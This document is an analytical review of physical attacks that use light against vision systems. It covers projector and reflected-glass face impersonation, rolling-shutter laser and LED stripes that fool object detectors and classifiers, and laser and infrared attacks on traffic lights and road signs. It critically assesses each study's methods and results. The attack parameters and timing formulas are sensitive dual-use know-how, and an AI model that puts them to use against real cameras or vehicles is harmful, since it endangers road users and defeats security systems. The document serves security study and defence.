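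The result against the commercial system is the most relevant to a real intruder, who would seldom have a copy of the model. It is also imprecise, because 15 successes in 25 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 40 to 80 per cent.

Resemblance to the target seems to have mattered less than it did for the infrared cap. Against FaceNet, people impersonated Rowan Atkinson about as often as they impersonated their closest matches in LFW. This is probably because a projector controls thousands of points on the face, while the cap controlled five spots.

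The researchers counted an impersonation as successful if any picture from the 30 seconds passed the threshold, which they had set so that the software would wrongly match two different people in one of every 10,000 comparisons. If the webcam took 30 pictures a second, each attempt involved 900 comparisons, and at most about 9 per cent of attempts would succeed by chance. Chance can't account for the impersonation results, although the risk of a false match is higher for lookalikes. But the success rates apply to a system that keeps trying for half a minute, and a system that takes one picture would be harder to fool.

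The dodging results are harder to interpret because the paper gives no separate rule for counting them. If one unrecognised picture counted as a success, a turned head could have caused it without any projected light. A person trying to get past a surveillance camera has to avoid recognition in every picture.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe why some attempts failed. Light that covered most of the face could stop the software from detecting the face, which makes an impersonation fail. Strong room lighting overpowered the projection, and a badly focused projector blurred it. The researchers did not measure how often each problem occurred.

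Later projector studies have focused on how the computed pattern degrades before it appears in the picture. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapt the pattern to the resolution and colours of the devices. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for how skin reflects the light and how the camera's image signal processor changes the result. Both additions address a weakness in the 2020 method, which assumed that light from the face and light from the projector simply add up in the picture.

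### A reflected face in front of the camera

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which angled glass reflects a hidden actor towards the audience. Their version has a pane of glass at 45 degrees between the face and the camera. A tablet lying flat beneath the glass displays another person's face. The glass reflects some of the tablet's light into the camera and lets most of the light from the real face through:

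I = (1 − R) · F + R · G

where F is the light from the face, G the light from the tablet and R the share that the glass reflects, about 9 per cent here. If the tablet and the face are equally bright, the picture is 91 per cent real face and 9 per cent ghost. If the tablet is ten times as bright, the two contribute 0.91 and 0.90, an almost even blend. The tests covered this whole range.

An attacker could probably reach the tenfold ratio indoors. The paper gives the tablet's maximum brightness as 1,000 candelas per square metre, and a face in ordinary office lighting has roughly 50. In direct sunlight a face can reach about 10,000, which would hide the reflection.

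However, Fitzsimmons and Czajka used photographs of 100 people instead of living subjects. Like the researchers who tested radio interference, they displayed their photographs on a laptop and filmed the screen, using a phone less than a metre away. They argue that photographs make the test easier to repeat and that living subjects would not change the main conclusions.

They tested five face models at two settings, at which a model wrongly accepts 1 per cent and 5 per cent of comparisons between different people. The table shows the share of video frames that each model accepted as the person on the tablet, or as a third person who appeared in neither photograph.

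| Model | Person on tablet, 1% setting | Third person, 1% setting | Person on tablet, 5% setting | Third person, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.47% | 0.08% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0.00% | 8.35% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0.00% | 9.30% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 6.07% | 20.35% |
| ArcFace | 0.00% | 13.46% | 6.73% | 25.34% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka call ArcFace the most vulnerable model, but at the 1 per cent setting it never accepted the person on the tablet. Nearly all its errors were matches to a third person. Such an error could open a door that admits anyone enrolled, but the attacker can't choose whom to impersonate. The paper also gives no rate of third-person matches for pictures without a reflection, and a model set to accept 5 per cent of strangers will produce some of these matches even without one.

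Impersonation of a chosen person succeeded most often against buffalo_l and AdaFace, in 5 to 10 per cent of frames. It almost never succeeded against MagFace, but MagFace also rejected about 15 per cent of genuine matches when there was no reflection, so some of its resistance may come from being strict in general. Both match thresholds are lenient, and the stricter one allows 100 times as many false matches as the threshold Nguyen and colleagues used.

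Dodging succeeds when a model no longer recognises the original person. At the 5 per cent setting, the models still recognised that person in anywhere from 37 per cent of frames (MagFace) to 62 per cent (buffalo_l). The reflection therefore hid people more often than it made the models identify them as a particular other person.

The paper also tested three spoof detectors, programs that check whether the camera is looking at a living person or at a fake such as a photograph. With the attack at full strength, 80 to 95 per cent of frames passed as live. But 90 to 95 per cent of frames with no reflection also passed, even though they showed photographs on a laptop screen, an ordinary spoof that the detectors should catch. For two of the three detectors, adding the reflection made a frame slightly less likely to pass. Because the detectors failed even without the attack, the test can't show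 whether the reflection would get a living attacker past a detector that works.

A separate test ran the attack frames through detectors for morphs, which are pictures that blend two people so that both match. At the stricter of two settings, between 16 and 61 per cent of the frames passed. The researchers trained these detectors themselves because they couldn't obtain the public ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the detectors used at borders would perform.

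A guard at a staffed checkpoint would notice someone holding glass and a tablet in front of the camera. The researchers instead suggest unattended kiosks and indoor security systems as targets, and say the equipment could fit in a laptop bag. The attacker would still have to keep the two faces aligned. The researchers lined up still photographs, but a real head moves and the reflection doesn't move with it.

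### Moving faces, liveness checks and depth cameras

A few well-documented successes in a small indoor trial are enough to establish that an attack is physically possible, but not to give a reliable success rate for other people, rooms and cameras. Of the trials described here, only the one by Nguyen and colleagues clearly tested natural head movement, and their volunteers stayed in view of a projector set up for the room. Nobody walked past a camera, as people do in a station or at a shop entrance.

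Liveness checks are a larger gap. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that detectors built for printed photographs and masks would miss projected light, but they didn't test any. Liu and colleagues argue that a projector has an advantage over a mask because it leaves the face uncovered. That seems plausible, since the camera is filming a living person who can blink and turn on request. A detector could still check for unnatural lighting on the face.

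A depth camera measures the shape of a face, which projected light doesn't change. If the system uses depth only to reject flat photographs, the attacker's own face should pass, and the colour picture could then match the victim. If the system compares the measured shape with a stored one, a pattern of visible light shouldn't be enough for a match. Light can also disturb the depth measurement, but that requires a different attack. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used no depth camera, although one of their spoof detectors estimates depth from an ordinary picture.

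Wang, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition. They distinguish laboratory tests from tests of complete systems, such as phone unlocking, in uncontrolled conditions. The four papers they cite for the second kind all used make-up, stickers or masks rather than light. The light trials also used old face-recognition models. Even *Ghost Attack* used models from before 2025, and there seems to be no published retest of the LED stripes or of Nguyen and colleagues' projections on a current model.

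## Laboratory measurements of rolling-shutter attacks

The stripes that a flickering lamp puts across a face can also disrupt software that detects cars, people or household objects. Two teams studied the effect in the laboratory in 2021. Köhler and colleagues pointed a pulsed laser at the lens and calculated how much of the picture each pulse would cover. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles and colleagues lit an object with a rapid sequence of colours, computed to make a classifier mislabel it.

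### How many rows one pulse lights

Suppose each row of the sensor starts collecting light a short time Δt after the row above it and continues for the exposure time t_exp. A laser pulse of length t_on adds light to a row if the pulse and the row's exposure overlap at all. The first affected row started almost t_exp before the pulse began, and the last one starts just before the pulse ends. The start times of the affected rows therefore span t_exp + t_on. Since one row starts every Δt, the pulse lights about

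N ≈ (t_exp + t_on) / Δt

rows. The exact number depends on when the pulse begins relative to the nearest row start. Köhler and colleagues call this offset o and obtain

N = ⌈(t_exp − o) / Δt⌉ + ⌈(t_on + o) / Δt⌉ − 1, with 0 ≤ o < Δt

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. An attacker who can't synchronise the laser with the camera doesn't know o, but can still calculate a lower and an upper bound:

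N_min = ⌈t_exp / Δt⌉ + ⌈t_on / Δt⌉ − 2

N_max = ⌈t_exp / Δt⌉ + ⌈t_on / Δt⌉

Manufacturers don't usually publish the delay between rows, so the paper estimates it from the frame rate F and the number of rows:

Δt = 1 / (F · N_rows)

This assumes that the camera goes through its rows at a steady pace for the whole time between two frames. The sensor may also have more rows than the video shows. Some sensors have a higher resolution for still pictures than for video, and in video mode the shutter still passes over the extra rows. A pulse that arrives while the shutter is on these extra rows does not appear in the picture.

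For example, an Axis surveillance camera in the study records 25 frames a second with 1,080 visible rows, but its shutter passes over 2,160. The delay between rows is therefore 1 / (25 × 2,160) seconds, or 18.5 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second). An exposure of 200 µs lasts 10.8 row delays, and a pulse of 533 µs lasts 28.8. These round up to 11 and 29, so the pulse lights between 38 and 40 rows. Trying every possible offset in the exact formula gives only 39 or 40, so the lower bound of 38 is valid but one row lower than necessary.

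The band is brightest in the middle, where about 18 rows receive laser light for their whole exposure. About 11 rows on each side receive it for only part of their exposure, so the band fades towards its edges.

If the laser sends f pulses a second, the number of bands in each picture is

N_bands = (f / F) · (N_visible / N_rows)

At 750 pulses a second, 30 pulses arrive during each frame, and 15 of them fall on visible rows. Each of those 15 produces a band about 40 rows high, so together the bands cover almost 600 of the 1,080 rows, or 55 per cent of the picture. The bands stay in place if the pulse rate is an exact multiple of the frame rate, and otherwise drift up or down from one frame to the next.

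These figures depend on the number of hidden rows, which the researchers had to estimate by counting the missing bands. Another version of the paper lists a total of about 2,880 rows for the Axis camera and a delay of 14.3 µs. With those values, the same pulse would light about 50 rows, and about 11 bands would be visible.

The figures for the second camera, a Logitech webcam, are not quite consistent. The paper lists 1,080 rows but gives a row delay of 46.3 µs at 30 frames a second, which is correct for 720 rows. With 1,080 rows, the delay would be 30.9 µs and the same pulse would light one and a half times as many rows.

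Poor light limits the attack because the camera exposes each row for longer. Daylight can exceed 30,000 lux at noon and falls to about 400 at sunset. With a 10-millisecond exposure, even the shortest pulse would light about 540 rows of the Axis camera, half the height of the visible picture. The attacker can then no longer produce fine bands, and the result is close to ordinary dazzling, so Köhler and colleagues considered only outdoor scenes with reasonable light when they tested the effect on object detectors.

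### Checking the formulas on real cameras

To check the formulas, the researchers put the laser and each of the two cameras in a dark enclosure, fixed the exposure time and filmed the bands against a black background. They let the bands drift slowly so that the recordings covered every position in the picture. The predicted and measured band heights matched very closely for the webcam. They differed by a small but consistent amount for the Axis camera, which the researchers attributed mainly to uncertainty about the number of hidden rows.

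The match holds when the exposure time is known, but an attacker who has to guess it may get a very different band. In the worst case the researchers examined, with the shortest pulses, a wrong guess made the band 6 times as tall as expected on the webcam and 11 times as tall on the Axis camera. With the longest pulses, the factor for the webcam fell to 1.6 because the pulse length then determines most of the height.

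Brightness was harder to predict than height because it depended on the camera's housing. Moving the laser to one side weakened the effect on the webcam, whose lens sits behind a flat surface, but strengthened it on the Axis camera, whose glass dome bends the light towards the lens. Greater distance strengthened the effect because the wider spot lit the lens more evenly, but the researchers tested only from half a metre to 5 metres. Farther away, the widening beam would eventually put less light into the lens, and the attacker would find it harder to keep the beam on the lens.

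In a broader bench test, the researchers attacked eight cameras without first measuring each one in detail. The laser disrupted the pictures from all seven rolling-shutter cameras but not from the one global-shutter camera. One camera is a small sample, but a global shutter would be expected to give this result.

### Bands laid over recorded video

To test object detectors, Köhler and colleagues cut the bands out of their dark recordings and laid them over video from two public collections, BDD100K (driving footage) and VIRAT (surveillance footage). They then counted how many objects two detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, no longer found. SSD locates and classifies objects in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. The simulation covered many combinations of exposure, pulse length and pulse rate, for a total of about 7 million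 frames.

The bands hid at most about 90 per cent of objects from SSD and 65 per cent from Faster R-CNN. The abstract gives a maximum of 75 per cent, and the conclusion repeats that figure for SSD. The 75 per cent figure may leave out the heaviest patterns, because according to the abstract the attacker limits the disturbance to keep the attack inconspicuous. An attacker who had to guess the exposure time would often do worse than these maxima.

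The researchers then tested how missed objects could affect driving, using the CARLA driving simulator and a self-driving program called Pylot. A pedestrian crossed in front of the car in one scene, and a cyclist did in the other. The table gives the probability of a collision, although the paper uses the term "safety infraction" for the cyclist scene under attack.

| Scene | Detector | Without bands | With bands |
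|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Pedestrian | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
| Cyclist | SSD | 15% | 65% |
| Cyclist | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |

Faster R-CNN did better than SSD with the pedestrian and much worse with the cyclist, so the video results don't establish that Faster R-CNN is the safer detector. The exact counts are also unclear, because the paper reports 50 runs of each scene without the attack, and 5 and 15 per cent of 50 are 2.5 and 7.5 runs.

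The simulated car used its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, only to work out its own position. It relied on a single camera to detect people in the road, so the collision rates apply to a car with no second way of detecting obstacles.

Laying bands over finished video also leaves out the camera's reactions to the laser. A real camera may shorten its exposure or refocus, which changes both the bands and the scene. Köhler and colleagues found that most of their settings did not trigger these reactions, but they did not model the reactions. They also note that a short pulse from a weak laser may not show up in bright surroundings. The simulation could still add a clear band to any frame.

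Cameras compress brightness with a gamma curve, usually with an exponent of about 2.2, so pixel values are not proportional to the light received. If the scene and the laser would each give a pixel the value 100 on their own, together they give it a value of about 137, not 200. An overlay that adds the finished pixel values therefore makes the bands too bright. The simulation in *Invisible Perturbations* corrects for this curve.

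The simulation also leaves out aiming, since the laser in effect hits the lens in every frame, even in footage from a moving car. Köhler and colleagues ran one physical check, placing printed pictures in front of a camera and firing the laser at it. The examples they show confirm that real bands can disturb both detectors, but the pictures didn't move and were lit by room light instead of daylight.

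### Bands compared with dazzling

An attacker who only wants to stop a camera from working could dazzle it with a steady laser, but this has limited effect in daylight. The light saturates one part of the picture, its effect falls off quickly outside that area, and a tint over the rest barely affects a detector that relies on edges and fine detail. Bands of light put false edges across the whole picture, including areas that a dazzling spot would leave readable.

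Köhler and colleagues also measured how much easier dazzling is to detect than a rolling-shutter attack. Some security cameras raise an alarm if a picture becomes too bright or changes too much at once. The researchers tested this kind of alarm using several measures of how far a frame departs from normal video, with the threshold set so that no normal frame would trigger it. The alarm caught every dazzled frame, but in the worst case only 6.55 per cent of the frames with bands.

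The worst case is the attack that is hardest to detect, which may not be the one that hides the most objects. Taller and more frequent bands disturb an object detector more, but they also change more pixels and are easier to catch. Requiring zero false alarms is also strict, since a single unusual frame, such as one taken as a car enters a tunnel, can raise the threshold. An operator who accepts an occasional false alarm would catch more attacks. These alarms also don't use the regular shape of the bands, which a detector trained on attacked frames can learn to recognise.

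The bands are unlikely to set off a simple alarm, but a guard watching the video would probably see them. The laser could also give the attacker away. For their measurements, the researchers used one several hundred times as powerful as a presentation pointer, which could injure the eyes of anyone who looked into the beam.

### Coloured stripes that aim at a chosen mistake

Sayles and colleagues wanted the software to make a particular mistake, so they used red, green and blue LEDs and calculated in advance the stripes the light would leave in the picture.

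Their model of the picture has two parts:

I = I_amb + I_sig · g(y)

I_amb is the picture under the ordinary room light alone, and I_sig is the picture under the LEDs alone at full brightness. The term g(y) is the share of that brightness that row y receives. It averages the LED signal f(t) over the time during which the row collects light:

g(y) = (1 / t_exp) ∫ f(t) dt, from t_y to t_y + t_exp

where t_y is the moment the row starts. As with the flickering room lamp, a long exposure evens out the differences between rows.

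The researchers had white-box access to the classifier, a network called ResNet-101 that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. This let them search for the signal f that minimises

E [ J( M( C( T(I_amb) + T(I_sig) · g(y + δ) ) ), k ) ]

M is the classifier, k is the class the attacker wants, and J again measures how far the classifier's answer is from k. E is an average over conditions the attacker can't control. T flips, rotates or enlarges the picture and slightly changes the room light. C simulates errors in how the LEDs produce colours and the camera records them. The shift δ moves the stripes up or down, because the attacker doesn't know when the camera will take its picture. In each round the program picks T, C and δ at random and adjusts the signal to work a little better under those conditions. After thousands of rounds, the signal should not depend on one exact pose or moment.

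This averaging worked for small changes in room light but not for large ones, where the search failed to converge on a signal. The researchers instead computed separate signals for different light levels and exposure times. An attacker would have to judge the conditions at the scene and choose the matching signal.

The attack also couldn't target just any wrong class, because the stripes are translucent, have a single colour each and run across the whole picture, so they can't imitate every object. For each object, the researchers first ran a short search for any mistake, then picked as targets the ten classes the classifier leaned towards most, leaving out near-synonyms such as "cup" for a coffee mug. The table gives simulated success rates for the easiest and the hardest of the three best targets.

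| Object | Easiest target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | Perfume, 99% | Ping-pong ball, 79% |
| Street sign | Monitor, 99% | Lipstick, 84% |
| Soccer ball | Pinwheel, 96% | Helmet, 66% |
| Teddy bear | Tennis ball, 92% | Eraser, 47% |
| Rifle | Bow, 76% | Binoculars, 35% |

Even among selected targets, the rates range from 35 to 99 per cent. An attacker who needs a particular mistake, such as a rifle being recognized as an umbrella, might find no signal that produces it.

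### The physical test with a mug

In the main physical test, the researchers photographed a coffee mug with a phone and tried to make the classifier label it "perfume". Without the attack, the classifier recognised the mug in every picture, with an average confidence of 68 per cent. With the LEDs running and an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second, it labelled the mug "perfume" in 84 per cent of 167 pictures taken from different angles and distances (a caption in the same paper gives 86 per cent). At 1/750 of a second, it did so in 72 per cent of 194 pictures. In a test with a second object, it labelled 79 per cent of pictures "whistle".

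A separate test varied only the exposure time. The attack succeeded about 94 per cent of the time at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, weakened at longer exposures, and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. The gap between 94 and 72 per cent at 1/750 suggests that moving the camera reduces the attack's success rate by about a fifth, despite the training on many poses.

The phone's row delay of about 10 µs explains why exposure time matters so much. At an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second, each row averages the light over the time in which 50 rows start, and at 1/250 of a second this rises to 400 rows. The software shrinks the picture from 3,024 rows to about 250 before classifying it, which reduces the blur to about 4 and 33 rows respectively. Stripes keep their shape when blurred over 4 rows, but blurring over 33 rows leaves only a few broad, pale bands.

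Room light also weakens the attack. It raises I_amb without changing the stripes, which reduces their contrast. The success rate fell as the LEDs' share of the total light decreased. In simulation, the attack was stable as long as the object filled more than about a tenth of the picture.

Sayles and colleagues expect such an attack in dim rooms or under controlled indoor lighting, for example through a smart bulb that an intruder has taken over. But the attack needs short exposures, and a camera choosing its own settings in an ordinary room at night would often expose for longer than 1/250 of a second. The bulb would have to outshine the other lamps and be bright enough to make the camera shorten its exposure, and a person in the room might well notice that.

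The paper claims that people can't see the flicker, but it bases this on the speed of the colour changes and does not report a test with viewers. Individual colours change within a fraction of a millisecond, which is too fast to see, but the whole sequence lasts as long as the camera takes to capture one picture. On this phone that is about 31 milliseconds, so the sequence repeats only about 33 times a second. If one half of the sequence were brighter overall than the other, a person could see the light flicker.

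### With and without knowledge of the target

Without feedback, Köhler and colleagues could set the number and height of the bands in their laser attack, but not their position. For their LED attack, Sayles and colleagues assume an attacker who has a copy of the classifier, knows which object the camera will see and controls much of the lighting. But this attacker can choose which mistake the classifier makes, at least from a short list.

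A third experiment falls between the two. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, aimed a laser at the camera but computed the timing of its pulses to fool a known classifier, ResNet50. As in the LED study, they did not know when the camera would take its picture, so they averaged over the possible moments. Any wrong answer counted as a success. In 254 trials with a coffee mug, the classifier was wrong 85 per cent of the time with four very short pulses per frame.

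Each of the four pulses lit 37 rows, so together they covered at most about a fifth of a picture roughly 720 rows high. The bands in the Axis example cover more than half. The comparison is loose, since classifying one mug is easier than detecting objects in a street scene, but it suggests that knowing the model lets an attacker succeed with less light.

Stein and Stern also tried to hide the laser, which Köhler and colleagues had not attempted. Because the eye sees only the average brightness, a laser that is on for about a ten-thousandth of the time looks faint. They calculated that people standing more than 5 degrees from the camera's line of sight would not notice it. Longer pulses raised the success rate to 98 per cent but widened the angle to 15 degrees. They calculated both angles from a model of human vision rather than measuring them with observers, and they ran the experiment in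 the dark, with no room light competing with the laser.

| Study | Where the light goes | What the attacker knows | Intended result | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler and colleagues | Into the lens | No access to video or detector | Hide as many objects as possible | Up to 90% of objects hidden from SSD, simulated on video |
| Stein and Stern | Into the lens | The classifier and the object | Any wrong class | 85% of 254 live trials |
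| *Invisible Perturbations* | Onto the object | The classifier, the object and the lighting | One chosen wrong class | 84% of 167 live pictures |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The first is a share of objects in recorded scenes, at the most damaging settings. The other two are shares of pictures of a single mug, so they provide little evidence of how the attack would work on other objects.

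### Tests on later detectors

SSD, Faster R-CNN and the ResNet classifiers are from 2015 and 2016, so the success rates are as dated as those for FaceNet and YOLOv3, but the row formulas don't depend on the software.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a retest in *L-HAWK*, attacking Faster R-CNN again along with YOLOv3 and the somewhat newer YOLOv5. Their laser stripe triggers a printed pattern, which is meant to have no effect until the stripe crosses it. In tests on digital images, the combination hid objects from the three detectors 95.3 per cent of the time on average.

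The researchers compared the pattern with and without the stripe but didn't compare the stripe alone with the two combined, so their results don't show how often the stripe alone would have hidden the same objects. Some of the effect probably comes from the stripe itself. Stop signs were the easiest objects to hide, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the green laser wiping out the sign's red colour.

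Their results also show that an attack computed in advance depends heavily on the exact look of the stripe. Light scatters inside the lens and leaves irregular noise around the stripe. When the researchers designed the pattern without a realistic model of this noise, the average success rate across all their types of attack was 41.8 per cent. With noise taken from real camera frames, it rose to 94.4 per cent. The simulation by Köhler and colleagues is less affected because its bands came from real recordings, which included the scatter in those two cameras.

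Other researchers have since projected stripes onto real road signs and traffic lights. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that stripes on a sign mislead the classifier but have a negligible effect on the detector that finds the sign. There seems to be no published test of stripes alone on a detector released in 2025 or later.

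## Trials on road signs, traffic lights and cars

In a laboratory test, one misread picture of a mug counts as a successful attack. But a car films the same sign or traffic light many times as it approaches, and its software can compare the frames before it acts. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Baidu's self-driving platform Apollo uses a 1.5-second window for its traffic-light decisions. That is 45 frames at 30 frames a second, so one misread frame may have no effect.

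An attack is more serious if it produces the same wrong answer in many consecutive frames, and most serious if it changes what the car does. Some teams have caused long runs of misread frames in tests with real light and a moving car. There is much less evidence that attacks change driving decisions.

### Changing the colour of a traffic light

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, pointed a pulsed laser at a car's camera to make a red traffic light look green, or a green one red. Because of the rolling shutter, each pulse colours only a stripe of rows in the picture, and the attacker wants that stripe to cover the traffic light. If the stripe covers only part of the light, it breaks up the outline and the detector often fails to find the light. A stripe that covers the whole light barely affects detection, so the researchers made theirs about one and a half times as tall as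 the light.

The attacker can't see the camera's picture, so they don't know where the stripe will land. Suppose the traffic light is 60 rows tall in a picture of 1,080 rows, and the stripe is 90 rows tall. The stripe covers the whole light only if its top edge falls within a span of 30 rows, so a randomly placed stripe has about a 3 per cent chance of doing so. Yan and colleagues suggest letting the stripe drift slowly through the picture, so that it eventually crosses the light and may cover it for a few seconds.

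Researchers attacked two recognition programs, Apollo's and one written for a traffic-light challenge run by the company Nexar. In a simulation on 240 street pictures, Apollo mistook 45 of 248 red lights for green and 86 of 250 green lights for red. Those counts use the laser setting that worked best on each light.

For the stationary tests with a real laser, the researchers used five cameras and a traffic light 5 to 15 metres away. The lamps were half the usual diameter, so these distances correspond to 10 to 30 metres for a full-size light. The table gives averages over the five cameras.

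| Intended change | Apollo: change succeeded | Apollo: no light found | Nexar program: change succeeded | Nexar program: no light found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red to green | 20% | 33% | 21% | 48% |
| Green to red | 42% | 36% | 66% | 33% |

Attempts to turn a red light green, the more dangerous change, succeeded about a fifth of the time. More often, the software failed to detect the traffic light. A car could use a detailed map to determine that a light should be there, and slow down. The two green-to-red rates average 54 per cent, although the paper's text gives an overall rate of 45 per cent.

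The success rates in the paper's abstract, 30 per cent for red to green and 86.25 per cent for green to red, are for the most vulnerable of the five cameras. Yan and colleagues believe that this camera uses the same sensor as Tesla cars, partly because of a thread in an owners' forum.

They then tested the attack on a moving car in two ways. In the first test, the laser was inside the car with the camera, so nobody had to aim it from outside. The car drove at 5 to 20 kilometres an hour near a traffic light, initially 30 metres away. Apollo misread the colour over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 runs, and in the best runs the error lasted more than a second.

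In the second test, a researcher stood 40 to 80 metres from the car and aimed the laser by hand through a telescope, keeping the beam on the camera in 77 of 88 runs, or 87.5 per cent (the paper prints 89.8). But Apollo read red as green in only 16 of 38 runs and green as red in 9 of 50, a combined success rate of 28 per cent. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop from 85 per cent to unsteady aim. They don't explain why changing red to green was easier in this test, when changing green to red had been easier in the stationary one.

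The roadside test showed that a person can hit the camera of a slowly moving car from a useful distance, but it required a laser strong enough to endanger the eyes of the people in the car.

### Aiming at the traffic light instead

In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024), Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues avoided the tracking problem by pointing the laser at the traffic light. Reflectors inside the housing scatter the beam, and the scattered light can mislead a car's recognition software.

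*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested Apollo, a second open driving platform called Autoware, and a network trained on a public set of traffic-light pictures. All three tests covered only classifying the light's colour, not the earlier step of finding the light in the picture. Yan and colleagues often failed at that step, so the results can't be compared directly. Scattered light inside the housing may disturb the outline less than a stripe across it does, but a classification test can't show this.

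### Keeping the stripes still

Guo and colleagues built GhostStripe, a system for attacking traffic sign recognition, and describe it in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. A flickering lamp near the sign produces coloured stripes, much as in *Invisible Perturbations*, but GhostStripe is designed to keep the same stripes on the sign in every frame.

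A lamp that repeats its colour sequence without pausing will drift out of step with the camera. If the sequence lasts 33.0 milliseconds and the camera starts a new frame every 33.3, the sequence starts 0.3 milliseconds earlier relative to the shutter with each frame. In a camera whose rows start 30 microseconds apart, this moves the stripes by 10 rows per frame, so they roll through a picture of about 1,100 rows in less than four seconds. GhostStripe prevents this by adding a short pause after each repetition, so that the sequence and pause together last exactly one frame.

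That would be enough for a parked car. When the car moves, the sign's position and size in the picture change. The sign's height in rows is inversely proportional to its distance, so it becomes 3.2 times as tall as the car approaches from 32 to 10 metres. If the stripes kept their width, the sign would span more and more of them, and the classifier would receive a different pattern in each frame.

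GhostStripe therefore measures the car's distance from the roadside and calculates which rows the sign will occupy. It then divides the time T between two frames into three parts:

T = t_wait + t_sign + t_pause

In each frame, the lamp waits for t_wait until the shutter reaches the sign, plays the colour sequence during t_sign while the shutter passes over it, and pauses for the rest of the frame. As the car gets closer, t_sign grows, and GhostStripe stretches the sequence to fill it so that each stripe stays on the same part of the sign.

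To do this exactly, the attacker has to know when each frame starts. One version of GhostStripe gets this timing from a sensor clamped around the camera's power cable, where the current changes in step with the frames. This version can target a specific wrong class, but someone, such as a dishonest mechanic, must first attach the sensor to the car. An attacker with that access could probably tamper with the camera more simply.

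The other version needs no access to the car and is the more realistic threat. It keeps the stripes still but can't control their height in the picture, so the attacker can't choose which wrong class the system outputs.

### How GhostStripe performed on the road

Guo and colleagues drove past a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour, between 9 am and 5 pm in partly cloudy weather. Their camera, the model recommended for cars running Apollo, could see the whole sign from 10 to 32 metres away. They trained the classifier, an eight-layer network based on the 2012 design AlexNet, on German signs. The table gives averages for an attacker with white-box knowledge of that classifier.

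| Light on the sign | Frames misread | Frames with the main wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Timed stripes set for one fixed distance | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe without the cable sensor | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe with the cable sensor | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

For the versions with the cable sensor, including the fixed-distance test, the "main wrong class" is the one the attacker intended. For the others, it is the most frequent wrong class. Uncontrolled stripes made the classifier wrong in more than half the frames, but its answers kept changing. A car could treat such unstable answers as a fault and hand control back to the driver. GhostStripe made the answers much steadier, especially with the cable sensor.

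The abstract gives a success rate of up to 94 per cent, and the introduction gives 94 and 97 per cent for the two versions, but these figures come from the best runs. Without the cable sensor, the median share of misread frames was 96.8 per cent and the average was 81.5 per cent, so the attack worked on almost every frame in a typical run but failed badly in some others. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how often such failures occur.

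Distance mattered more than speed. The version with the cable sensor produced the intended class in 46.7 per cent of frames when the sign first came into view, and in more than 80 per cent within 25 metres. Results did not clearly differ between about 10, 20 and 30 kilometres an hour, but even 30 is slow for most roads. At 10 kilometres an hour, a car takes about 8 seconds to cover the 22 metres of the test, or about 240 camera frames. At 50 kilometres an hour it takes 1.6 seconds, barely longer than Apollo's decision window for traffic lights. The higher speed would leave less time for the attack to produce a long run of errors and for the car to recover from one.

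Stop signs were also easier to attack than some other signs. In stationary tests at 16 metres, the classifier misread a "yield" sign in 54.8 per cent of frames when the attacker knew its inner workings, and never when the attacker could only submit pictures and read the scores. Guo and colleagues think the sign's triangular shape protects it. Success also depended on which misreading the attacker aimed for. Attackers who knew the classifier's inner workings made it read an 80 km/h speed-limit sign as a stop sign in 99.6 per cent of frames, but without that knowledge the rate was 10.9 per cent.

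### Infrared light on cameras and signs

The attacks in *I Can See the Light* and *Invisible Reflections* use near-infrared light. They require a camera that lets this light through, but not one with a rolling shutter. Wang, Yao and colleagues used infrared lamps to create false traffic lights and objects in a car's camera image. The lamps also interfered with the software that locates the car from landmarks in the image, because it can mistake a magenta infrared spot for a fixed landmark.

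Sato and colleagues instead reflected an infrared laser off the sign. They tested four infrared-sensitive cameras and two kinds of sign-recognition system. The success rate reached 100 per cent in stationary indoor tests and was at least 80.5 per cent in outdoor tests from a car moving at no more than 13 kilometres an hour. *WIP: Infrared Laser Reflection Attack Against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2023), apparently a preliminary version of this work, explains that the team chose infrared because people can't see it and so can't guard against it, whereas they can see a sticker on a sign and react to it.

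Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, replaced the laser with infrared LEDs on spinning blades in front of the sign. Shops use similar fans with visible LEDs for advertisements that seem to float in the air. The blades light up only a narrow strip at any moment, but a camera records a complete disc if it exposes for at least one full turn:

t_exp ≥ 1 / f

where f is the number of turns per second. At 30 turns a second, the exposure must last at least 33 milliseconds. In bright daylight a camera may expose for only one millisecond, and the blades would have to turn 60,000 times a minute. Kühr and colleagues therefore ruled out bright daylight and tested the display indoors and in the dark.

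The researchers filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h speed limit sign from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. They measured the attack's success rate as the share of misread frames in a 30-second video. With the LEDs off and the blades still spinning, the two main classifiers almost always read the signs correctly, so the blades alone did not cause the errors.

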